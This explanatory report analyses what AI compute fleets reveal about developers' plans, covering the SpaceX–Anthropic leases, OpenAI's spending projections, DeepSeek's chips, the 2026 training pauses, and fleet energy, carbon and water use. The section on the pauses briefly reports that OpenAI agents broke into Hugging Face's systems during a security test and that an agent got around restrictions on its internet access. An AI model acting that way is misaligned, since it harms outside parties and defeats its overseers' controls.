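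The network between the chips can also indicate whether a site is meant for training. A large training run needs fast links across the whole cluster. A finished model usually runs on a much smaller group of chips, so a company that only served users would gain little from linking all the groups so tightly. This is the cost difference that Spence's argument requires. Satellite images don't show the cables, so the evidence has to come from technical disclosures or equipment suppliers. Even a fast network shows only that someone expects training to happen there, and a landlord might install one to attract a tenant who wants to train models.

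Contract penalties show how much a customer would have to pay to change course. Google can leave its SpaceX rental deal on 90 days' notice after the ramp-up, so its commitment is shorter than the headline length. A customer that owed most of the remaining rent on leaving would sign only if it expected to need the chips. The smallest amount the customer must pay is a better measure of commitment than the "up to" figure in the announcement, which may be far higher.

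Financing terms show whose money is at risk. In the circular deals that Fortune describes, cloud companies and chipmakers take stakes in AI developers, which commit to buying chips or computing from them for years. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to supply. The cloud company has given up $6 billion in resources in exchange for shares. Both the investment and the purchase are weaker evidence of the spender's intentions than spending $10 billion of its own cash would be.

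Borrowing has a similar effect when lenders bear the loss. BIS researchers expect AI companies to rely less on operating cash flow and more on debt, with private lenders playing a rapidly growing part. A developer that must repay whatever happens has made a strong commitment, but it may be able to walk away if only a separate company that owns the site has to repay. Quartz (2026) reports from the BIS that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and may even pledge the same asset more than once. Outsiders therefore often can't tell who must repay. Until the terms are known, the headline sum deserves little more weight than an announcement.

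## Testing the inference against what developers did next

A finished cluster that a developer keeps for its own training is good evidence that it wants to build frontier models. In 2024 xAI built such a cluster, Colossus 1 in Memphis, and trained its Grok models there, and few people doubted the site's purpose. In May 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX, leased the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

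### The Colossus 1 lease

The lease covers more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and about 300 MW. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes two opposite accounts of what it meant. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, called it "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model". He argued that a company trying to stay at the frontier doesn't give up capacity for training or inference. Musk said he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

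Many people went further than Mollick and concluded that xAI was abandoning Grok. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a misconception because xAI was keeping its larger site for its own work. Five weeks later he had to add that Anthropic had also booked capacity at Colossus 2 and that Google was buying capacity from xAI.

SpaceX had disclosed the wider deal on 20 May, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), described contracts with Anthropic for both sites and stated that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2. Musk was right about where Grok was training, but SpaceX was also renting capacity at that site to Anthropic. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* gives the total from the prospectus as about 325,000 GPUs, which puts roughly 105,000 of them at Colossus 2.

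GPU counts exaggerate how much computing SpaceX gave up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Colossus 1 has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, together equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in June. Colossus 1 held a third of SpaceX's GPUs but less than a fifth of its computing capacity. With the GPUs at Colossus 2 included, Anthropic's share was just under 40%.

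The mixture of chips may also have made Colossus 1 poorly suited to training. In a large training run, every GPU has to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so fast chips wait for slow ones. Tom's Hardware cites a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, and puts xAI's utilisation at a reported 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. The mixture affects inference much less, because inference runs on smaller groups of chips.

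That explanation is only partly convincing. The H100 and the H200 have the same peak speed and differ mainly in memory, so xAI could have trained on 200,000 well-matched chips and used the GB200s for something else. xAI also released Grok 4, whose training run is the largest known to Epoch AI, three months before the first chips at Colossus 2 came online. That counts against the article's headline, which says Colossus 1 "couldn't be used to train Grok". More likely, Colossus 1 had become the company's second-best site. If the 11% figure is right, it could do only about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 100 days, half of what Grok 4 needed.

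Mollick and Musk disagreed, in effect, about how likely a company that still meant to train frontier models would be to lease out a site. Suppose an observer was 80% sure before the lease that SpaceX had that aim. If a company with that aim and a better site elsewhere would lease out its old one 30% of the time, and a company that had given up would do so 60% of the time, the observer's confidence should fall to 67%. Under Mollick's rule, ambitious companies almost never do this, and if the first figure is 2% instead of 30%, confidence falls to 12%.

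Later reporting supports Mollick's view of Grok better than his view of SpaceX. In October, Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) described Grok as overshadowed by its rivals and reported that SpaceX earned its AI revenue mainly by renting out capacity. One customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic.

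But SpaceX hadn't stopped building. Tesla Mag reports that the AI division invested $16.44 billion in the quarter, more than twice its revenue of $7.56 billion. Some of the investment could be for Grok and some for tenants, but the total doesn't separate the two.

SpaceX's prospectus suggests that observers overestimated how much computing Grok needed because they inferred it from the size of the fleet. The company described the lease as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. It also warned investors that it would have to balance Grok 5's training against its customers' needs.

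### What Anthropic pays

Under the contracts signed in May, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) took the monthly figure from SpaceX's filing, which sets these terms. Early reports also gave a figure of $5 billion to $6 billion a year, about a third as much.

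The lower figure is an estimate by Mirae's analysts of what Colossus 1 could earn at typical hourly rents, made before anyone had published the contract's terms. It left out Colossus 2, but that explains only part of the gap. At Mirae's rates, 325,000 GPUs would earn $7.4 billion to $8.9 billion a year. The actual price works out at about $5.30 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.60 to $3.10 in Mirae's estimate. Blackwell GPUs rent for more than H100s, and Anthropic needed capacity urgently.

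SpaceX and Anthropic have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic disclosed in October that it could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for compute through 2029, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The rent should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

The guaranteed part is much smaller. Neither side can cancel the contracts before dates in January and March 2027, but after that either can leave on 90 days' notice, so the contracts could end as early as late April and late June. Even if Anthropic paid the full rate until the end of June, it would pay less than $22 billion from December onwards, under a fifth of the headline sum.

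In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated online. According to it, the contract wouldn't run past mid-2027. Musk responded that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice. The exit terms also matter for judging SpaceX's plans, because a company that can recover its chips in a few months can still choose to train on them.

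### OpenAI's spending totals

OpenAI's case depends on announced spending. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Later figures seemed to show the company pulling back and then expanding rapidly.

| When reported | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Commitments over eight years, for 30 GW |
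| February 2026 | about $600 billion | OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 |
| July 2026 | about $750 billion | The same projection, revised |
| September 2026 | about $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
| November 2026 | $614 billion | An outside estimate from disclosed contracts, through 2030 |
| December 2026 | about $750 billion | Compute spending to the end of the decade |

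Only the $600 billion and the two $750 billion figures clearly measure the same thing. Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the February projection of $600 billion, which came from a source who had spoken to Reuters. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported the increase in July and attributed it to new agreements with cloud companies. On this measure, OpenAI's planned spending grew by 25% in about five months.

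The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may not have been a cut. The larger sum covers about three more years, when a growing company would spend the most. If spending rose by about 23% a year, the first five years of a $1.4 trillion plan would cost $600 billion, and OpenAI was projecting much faster growth than that.

The two totals may also cover different parties' spending. Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 GW gives $47 billion per gigawatt, the same as Bernstein's estimate of the full cost of building a site with Nvidia's newest chips. OpenAI rents much of its capacity, so its partners would pay most of that cost up front and recover it through rent, some of it after 2030.

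The $856 billion figure became public in September, but it came from a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal, as Stan (2026) explains in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Because both figures date from July, they can't show that the plan grew between July and September. Part of the difference may come from the definition, since the presentation covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power.

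OpenAI also gave the two figures to different audiences. It gave investors the $600 billion figure while it was preparing to list its shares, when it had reason to make its spending look affordable. It gave the $856 billion figure to a possible partner in a computing deal, who would find a large customer more attractive. There is no evidence that OpenAI was dishonest about either figure, but companies can choose which costs to include.

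Readers also confuse compute spending with cash burn, the amount by which a company's spending exceeds its income. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, the July presentation projected $840 billion of revenue, $856 billion for computing and infrastructure, and $262 billion for everything else:

840 − 856 − 262 = −278

In May, OpenAI had projected that it would burn $305 billion, so its expected cash burn fell even as its compute plans grew. The $45 billion in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) is also a shortfall, so OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 could be higher or lower.

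The latest figure is again about $750 billion, from a Wall Street Journal report in early December. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) repeats it, but the commentary is openly scornful of OpenAI's finances and is less trustworthy than the figure.

Contracts are a better test of how serious the plan is. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that in November Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and estimated that they would cost $614 billion through 2030. The largest agreements are about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. The $614 billion estimate leaves $136 billion of the projected $750 billion without a disclosed contract.

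Even the $614 billion assumes every contract goes to plan. OpenAI generally starts paying when a partner delivers capacity, so a delayed or cancelled site would postpone or reduce the bill. Bernstein expects annual spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031, just outside the period most of the headline totals cover.

The comparable projection soon rose, so people who took the February figure to mean that OpenAI wanted less compute were wrong about its plans. It is less certain that OpenAI can pay for them. Freedom Bunker, citing the Journal, reports that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged since September and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027. If revenue falls short of that, the company could end up with a much smaller fleet than it wanted, and observers who infer its ambitions from the fleet would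 underestimate them.

### DeepSeek's hidden stock

Observers had the opposite problem with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. They knew a great deal about one training run and very little about how many chips the company had.

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, described training on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had made the H800 for China after the United States restricted exports of the A100 and H100 in October 2022. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is 57 days on 2,048 GPUs. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million.

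The numbers are consistent with one another. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At the H800's 16-bit peak, 2.788 million GPU-hours could provide about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run needed a utilisation of about 33%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, where the peak is twice as high, and measured against that peak the utilisation is about 17%. Both figures are believable for a well-run cluster, so a secret fleet isn't needed to explain the model.

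DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered one training run. The company said it excluded earlier research and experiments, but much of the commentary treated it as the price of becoming a frontier developer. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day as investors questioned whether anyone still needed giant GPU fleets. The big American companies then spent more on data centres.

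DeepSeek also had chips that the V3 run didn't use. Its parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the export controls. An A100 has roughly 0.32 times the computing power of an H100, so the cluster equaled about 3,200 H100s, more than the V3 cluster. In September 2025, in material published with a paper on R1 in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them in preparatory work.

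The number of newer chips DeepSeek obtained is still disputed. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood it to have about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 GPUs, but its figure covered the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the slower chips Nvidia made for China. It thought about 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s. Most of the rest would be H20s, which have only about 15% of the H100's computing power.

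| Claim about DeepSeek's chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| V3 training cluster (2,048 H800s) | 2,000 |
| High-Flyer's A100s (10,000) | 3,200 |
| SemiAnalysis estimate (50,000 Hopper GPUs) | 24,500 |
| Wang's claim (50,000 H100s) | 50,000 |

The two estimates of "50,000" therefore differ by a factor of two in computing capacity. They also differ legally, because selling H100s to China would have broken the export rules, while selling H800s and H20s was legal for part of the period. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the controls began. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published evidence that would settle the dispute.

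The V3 run doesn't establish the size of DeepSeek's fleet either. Final training runs took 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied. If the same was true of DeepSeek, its research and development would have occupied about 1,400 to 3,200 H800s for a year. This is consistent with a fleet of a few thousand, but it doesn't rule out a much larger one that was also used to serve users or run the hedge fund's work.

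The 10,000 GPUs that the hedge fund High-Flyer had in 2021 would have been weak evidence that it planned to build frontier language models. High-Flyer used AI for trading, and an observer who thought the GPUs were for that would have been right at the time. It founded DeepSeek only in 2023. Chips can outlast the purpose they were bought for, as the H100s at Colossus 1 also did.

DeepSeek's small visible fleet was also poor evidence that it lacked ambition. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been the obstacle. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's world knowledge to having used less training compute than the leading developers. The company wanted to compete at the frontier and came close to it with far fewer chips.

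### Building through the pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training and called for the industry to slow down, while arranging to use far more chips.

In July, during a security test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, after this incident, OpenAI announced its first pause, stopping some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In late September it paused training and some other uses of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

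On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

Late that month, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic had already committed to about 80% of that, which was payable whether or not it used the capacity, or under contracts it couldn't cancel. These commitments were $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom.

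The SpaceX contracts also grew, from up to $84.5 billion in the confidential draft to up to $120.5 billion in the public prospectus of 26 October, and the two companies were still amending them that month. Other totals for Anthropic are harder to compare. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, while MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK cautions that such figures mix fixed commitments with possible spending.

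 The MarketWatch total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, isn't one that Anthropic itself disclosed.

One interpretation is that the contracts show what the companies really want and that their calls for pacing are insincere. Anthropic's accounts give this some support. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of the company's compute spending went on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of its models. A developer that only wanted to keep up with customer demand wouldn't divide its spending this way.

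The other interpretation is that the companies need the capacity whatever they decide about training. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. Before the Colossus 1 lease, it had been rationing access to its models, and its core services were working only about 99.1% of the time, which amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year, according to Ji. It used the lease to raise customers' limits. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, so a fleet that looked excessive when Anthropic ordered it could soon be too small.

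The 27% isn't enough to choose between these interpretations, because Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool. It can rent Colossus 1 to serve customers and use other chips for training, or pause training and use those chips to serve customers. The early 2026 spending split also predates the pauses, so it can't show how Anthropic responded to them.

The timing further weakens the charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of what opened in the autumn of 2026 reflected decisions made in 2025. The contract changes in October are more informative because they came after Amodei's essay. But he had asked for a coordinated slowdown, and a developer that sincerely wanted one would probably keep buying chips until there was an agreement if it expected its rivals to keep going until then.

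Suppose 85% of developers who sincerely favoured pacing would keep building under those conditions, along with 95% of those who didn't. If an observer was initially 50% confident that a developer was sincere, seeing it build would lower that confidence to only 47%.

The pauses are weak evidence of restraint because short ones are fairly cheap. Epoch AI puts the cost of owning and running a gigawatt of capacity at $8.5 billion a year, so leaving it idle for two weeks would waste about $330 million. If the developer moves the chips to paying customers instead, the pause costs much less. The developer may still lose time to competitors, but OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2, by the end of November.

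A longer pause would be a more serious test because developers would have to keep paying for compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of mid-2026. Anthropic needs much more revenue to pay for that, and new models are one of the main ways to get it. OpenAI's sales jumped after GPT-6 and stalled when customers took less interest in GPT-6.2. Even if both companies meant what they said in September about pacing, when these payments fall due they could find that they can't afford to slow down.

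## Estimating the energy, carbon and water a fleet uses

A fleet uses electricity whatever its owner means to do with it. The usual way to estimate the amount is:

Yearly energy = IT power × PUE × average load × 8,760 hours

The average load is the share of the site's maximum power that it draws over a year. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI estimates 1,037 MW of IT power and uses a default PUE of 1.2. With an assumed load of 80%:

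1,037 MW × 1.2 × 0.8 × 8,760 h ≈ 8.7 million MWh, or 8.7 TWh

The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). New Carlisle at its present size would account for about 1.8% of that. The site was smaller for most of 2026, so at the same load it probably used nearer 7.5 TWh that year.

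The average load is a guess, and published figures for it vary widely.

| Average load | Where the figure comes from | New Carlisle, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | IEA, all data centres in 2025 | 5.2 |
| 52% | IEA, sites of the giant cloud companies in 2025 | 5.7 |
| 60% | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.5 |
| 70% | IEA's assumption for sites with onsite gas | 7.6 |
| 80% | High end of Epoch AI's range | 8.7 |

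The IEA's averages include conventional servers that sit idle much of the time. A site used by Anthropic, which has had more customers than it could serve, should be busier than those averages. Still, 8.7 TWh is best read as a high estimate, partly because the PUE of 1.2 applies at full capacity, while the IEA's yearly average for giant cloud companies is 1.13. The IT power is also uncertain by a factor of 1.4, which alone gives a range of 6.2 to 12.2 TWh.

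### From energy to carbon

Carbon emissions equal the energy used multiplied by the grid's emission factor, the amount of CO2 released per unit of electricity. The US Energy Information Administration's *Indiana Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) gives 1,393 pounds per MWh, or 632 grams per kWh, for Indiana, where New Carlisle is located. At that rate, using 8.7 TWh a year emits about 5.5 million tonnes of CO2 annually.

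Indiana's factor is high because coal is its main source of electricity. The table shows what the same site would emit with other electricity supplies. The regional averages are IEA figures for 2024, taken from *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025).

| Electricity supply | Grams of CO2 per kWh | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| European average | 174 | 1.5 |
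| US average | 321 | 2.8 |
| World average | 445 | 3.9 |
| Onsite gas turbines, 40% efficient | 505 | 4.4 |
| Indiana, 2024 | 632 | 5.5 |

LowCarbonPower's *Electricity in Indiana in 2025/2026* gives a newer figure of 547 grams for the year to June 2026, which would give 4.8 million tonnes. LowCarbonPower's own series rose slightly over that year, so the lower figure comes from a difference in method rather than a cleaner grid. That difference probably includes how each source treats imported power.

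State averages are rough because electricity crosses state lines. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Summary Data* (2025) instead gives emission factors for regions of the grid. Cornerstone's *Emission Factors Hub 2026* (2026) has updated the electricity factors with 2024 data.

Burning natural gas releases about 202 grams of CO2 per kWh of heat, so a turbine that turns 40% of the heat into electricity, as the IEA assumes for onsite plants, releases 505 grams per kWh of electricity. Switching New Carlisle to onsite gas would cut its emissions by a fifth, because Indiana gets so much of its electricity from coal. The same switch at a site on an average American grid would raise emissions by more than half. Methane leaking from wells and pipelines would add to the warming in either case.

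Estimates of energy use from onsite gas will be too high if they assume that every turbine runs at full power. Spencer and Singh calculate that a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to match the reliability of a grid, because turbines break down and need maintenance. The permit for Colossus 2 covers 1.2 GW of turbines. Running constantly at full power, they would generate 10.5 TWh a year and release 5.3 million tonnes of CO2. If a third of the capacity is spare and the site runs at 70% load, the figures fall to 4.9 TWh and 2.5 million tonnes.

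### Which emissions to count

These calculations use average emission factors, which are a grid's total emissions divided by the total electricity it generates. A marginal factor counts only the emissions caused by extra demand, whether from existing plants running more or from new plants built to meet it. Suppose half of a grid's electricity comes from nuclear plants already running at full power and half from gas plants that emit 500 grams per kWh. The average factor is 250 grams per kWh, but the marginal factor is 500 because the gas plants would have to supply a new data centre's electricity.

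The marginal factor can also be lower than the average. New Carlisle would add 3.5 million tonnes a year if efficient gas plants, at about 400 grams per kWh, met its demand, and 8.7 million if coal plants, at about 1,000 grams, met it. The average factor is suited to dividing existing emissions among users, and the marginal factor to estimating how emissions would differ without the site. The marginal factor is harder to measure because nobody can observe the grid without the site.

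Over several years, a fleet's carbon emissions also depend on which new power plants get built. Spencer and Singh project that between 2025 and 2030 renewable generation for data centres will grow by more than 200 TWh, to 360 TWh, and that gas generation will more than double, to 340 TWh. This suggests that new sites will use a mix of clean and dirty power. The projection assigns electricity to data centres without comparing the result with a world that has fewer of them, so it isn't a true marginal estimate.

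Companies that buy renewable power can report much lower emissions than they would using the local grid's emission factor. Under the usual accounting rules, a location-based figure uses that factor, and a market-based figure uses the company's electricity contracts. If New Carlisle's operator bought 8.7 TWh a year from wind farms elsewhere, its market-based emissions would be zero, while the power plants around the site might burn as much coal as before.

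Whether such a contract reduces emissions depends mostly on whether it causes someone to build a wind farm. A long-term contract that a developer can borrow against may well do that, but a certificate bought from an existing wind farm probably won't. Market-based totals don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters for the whole industry because, according to the IEA, data-centre companies have now signed renewable contracts for an amount of electricity equal to almost half of what data centres use.

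Timing also matters. Most companies match their clean power purchases to their use over a year, so surplus solar power at noon can offset coal power at night. Google and Microsoft aim to match the two every hour by 2030. Spencer and Singh find that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of hours at about the cost of yearly matching, but that getting close to 100% costs more because it needs more storage.

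If one company claims a wind farm's electricity, its neighbours shouldn't also count it in their own average. Green-e's *Residual Mix Emissions Rate Tables* corrects for this in the United States by subtracting certified renewable sales from a region's generation and dividing the region's emissions by what is left. In a region that generates 100 TWh and emits 40 million tonnes, the average is 400 grams per kWh. If buyers have claimed 20 TWh of renewable power, the average for everyone else is 500 grams.

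All these figures exclude emissions from making chips, servers and buildings. De Vries-Gao cites an estimate that manufacturing causes 23% of information technology's footprint, but a smaller share of data centres' footprint because they use so much electricity. If the share were 23% at New Carlisle, the total would rise from 5.5 to 7.2 million tonnes a year. On a clean grid, manufacturing would be a much larger share of the total.

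An analyst who includes manufacturing emissions has to spread them over the equipment's life, so chips replaced after three years have twice the yearly manufacturing emissions of chips that last six. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* offers a calculator that states the assumed lifespan, location, time of use and PUE. It notes that most AI papers report computing use only in units such as GPU hours, which aren't enough for readers to work out emissions.

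### Water on site and at power plants

Water counts as consumed when it isn't available for reuse afterwards, usually because it has evaporated. Data centres evaporate water on site for cooling, power plants consume more while generating their electricity, and chip factories also use water. For 2023, the IEA estimated consumption at 140 billion litres on site, 373 billion at power plants and 47 billion for making hardware.

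Amazon reports using an average of 0.15 litres of water on site for each kWh that its computing equipment consumes. If New Carlisle is typical of Amazon's sites, it uses about 1.1 billion litres a year for cooling. De Vries-Gao estimates that power plants consume an average of 3.4 litres for each kWh used by the American data centres of Google, Meta and Apple. At that rate, generating New Carlisle's electricity would take about 30 billion litres a year, or 27 times as much as cooling the site.

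A company that reports only its on-site water leaves out most of the water it consumes. Of the companies that de Vries-Gao examined, only Meta reported the water used to generate its electricity. Google left this water out of its study of its Gemini AI model on the grounds that Google doesn't fully control it. De Vries-Gao objects that companies already report the carbon from purchased electricity, which they don't fully control either.

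Estimates of the water used by power plants vary far more than estimates of carbon. The IEA's total for 2023 works out at 1.04 litres per kWh, while Meta's report gives 3.6 and an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for American data centres gives 4.5. De Vries-Gao concludes that the IEA's figure is probably too low.

Hydropower may explain much of the gap. Reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation, and analysts disagree about whether to count that water as part of the power station's use. In de Vries-Gao's calculation for Meta's American sites, the site in Prineville, Oregon, a state with a lot of hydropower, used 13% of the electricity but accounted for 42% of the water. Evaporation from a reservoir that also supplies farms and towns is a much weaker reason to worry about a data centre than water pumped from a depleted aquifer, but a national total in litres doesn't distinguish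 between them.

### Worldwide totals and projections

De Vries-Gao estimates that in 2025 AI systems caused between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of CO2 emissions and consumed between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres of water. For comparison, New York City emitted 52.2 million tonnes of CO2 in 2023.

These ranges reflect growth in power demand during 2025 rather than margins of error. De Vries-Gao started from an estimate that the world's AI systems needed 9.4 GW at the end of 2024 and might need 23 GW by the end of 2025. The low figures assume 9.4 GW for all of 2025, and the high figures assume 23 GW. Since the fleet was growing throughout the year, the most natural single estimate is near the middle, at about 140 TWh and 56 million tonnes. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025, so the two sources agree quite well on energy.

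They agree less well on water. At the IEA's rates per kWh, the same electricity would account for only about 120 to 290 billion litres. ScienceBlog's *AI Data Centers Map Their (Massive) Footprint* reports on a Cornell University study that models the United States state by state. The study projects 24 to 44 million tonnes of CO2 and 731 to 1,125 billion litres of water a year for 2030, which is between two and a half and three times as much water per tonne of CO2 as in de Vries-Gao's estimate.

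For carbon, the main uncertainty is where the chips are. De Vries-Gao used a carbon intensity of 396 grams per kWh, the IEA average for all data centres in 2024. The American companies he examined ranged from 320 to 350 grams, while the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu had 570 and 640. He set aside an estimate of 548 grams for American data centres because the preprint it came from didn't explain why the figure had risen since 2018.

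The newest AI sites may emit more carbon per kWh than these averages. New Carlisle draws on a grid at 632 grams, and a site with its own gas turbines emits about 505. If more of the new capacity resembles these sites, company averages from 2024 will understate AI's emissions. De Vries-Gao's factor is also per kWh generated, so it doesn't account for electricity lost on the way to the data centre. Dividing the IEA's emissions by the electricity data centres consumed gives about 437 grams, or 10% more.

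Missing disclosures make these estimates harder to check. Amazon reported location-based emissions of 17.8 million tonnes for 2024, the most of any company in the study, but not how much electricity it used. At the carbon intensity of its American peers, that implies 51 to 56 TWh for the whole company, including its warehouses and shops. The IEA instead estimated the electricity use of Amazon's data centres from their reported water use. Subtracting what the other three companies reported from the IEA's total for the four largest cloud companies leaves about 31 TWh for Amazon. Warehouses may account for some of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much.

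The IEA's April 2026 report is the most thorough source for projections of total data centre electricity use. It found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Use by all data centres rose 17%, compared with 3% for total electricity demand (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). In the report's central projection, all data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and AI-focused sites use 465 TWh of that.

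The IEA bases this projection on how many servers manufacturers are likely to ship and gives little weight to announced plans. It then estimates how much electricity those servers will use. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who think the supply of high-speed memory limits production to about 25 GW of AI servers a year until 2027. The 20 GW that Musk aims to add at SpaceX in 2027 would take up four-fifths of that annual limit.

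If AI-focused sites triple their electricity use by 2030, it grows by about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and chips did 40% more computation per watt each year, electricity use would nearly double annually. In the IEA's central projection, the build-out therefore slows sharply. The IEA's other cases range only from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030, but from 942 to 1,637 TWh in 2035, by which time manufacturers could have built new factories.

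The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, which is about 2% of emissions from electricity generation and about twice the 182 million tonnes it estimated for 2024. Their electricity use nearly triples between those two years, from 416 to 1,193 TWh, so the projection depends on emissions per kWh falling by about a third. Without that fall, emissions would exceed 500 million tonnes.

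In an earlier presentation, the IEA (2025) gave a figure of up to 500 million tonnes for the same year, or 1.5% of emissions from all energy use, including transport and heating. The percentage is smaller, although the tonnage is larger, because this total covers more sources of emissions.

The IEA also expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plants to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, out of more than 100 GW planned. If they have the spare capacity and load described above, those plants would generate roughly 60 to 110 TWh and emit about 30 to 55 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Emissions would be lower if developers used the turbines only until they got a grid connection, as some plan to.

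### Small prompts and large fleets

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for about a minute and a half. Spencer and Singh compared this with two similar figures from the same year. OpenAI reported 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, and Microsoft researchers estimated a median of 0.34 Wh for very large models. In April 2026 Spencer and Singh had no newer company figures, but they expected the true values to have fallen already.

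Answering short questions does not require gigawatt sites. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, New Carlisle's 8.7 TWh a year would cover about 100 billion prompts a day, ten times the number of internet searches worldwide. Spencer and Singh assumed a higher figure of 1 Wh per prompt, and at 10 billion prompts a day that comes to 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use.

The prompt figures can be right even if the fleets need that much electricity, because text prompts are a small part of the work. A median also barely reflects heavy use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 240 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is about 2.6 Wh, and total energy use depends on the average.

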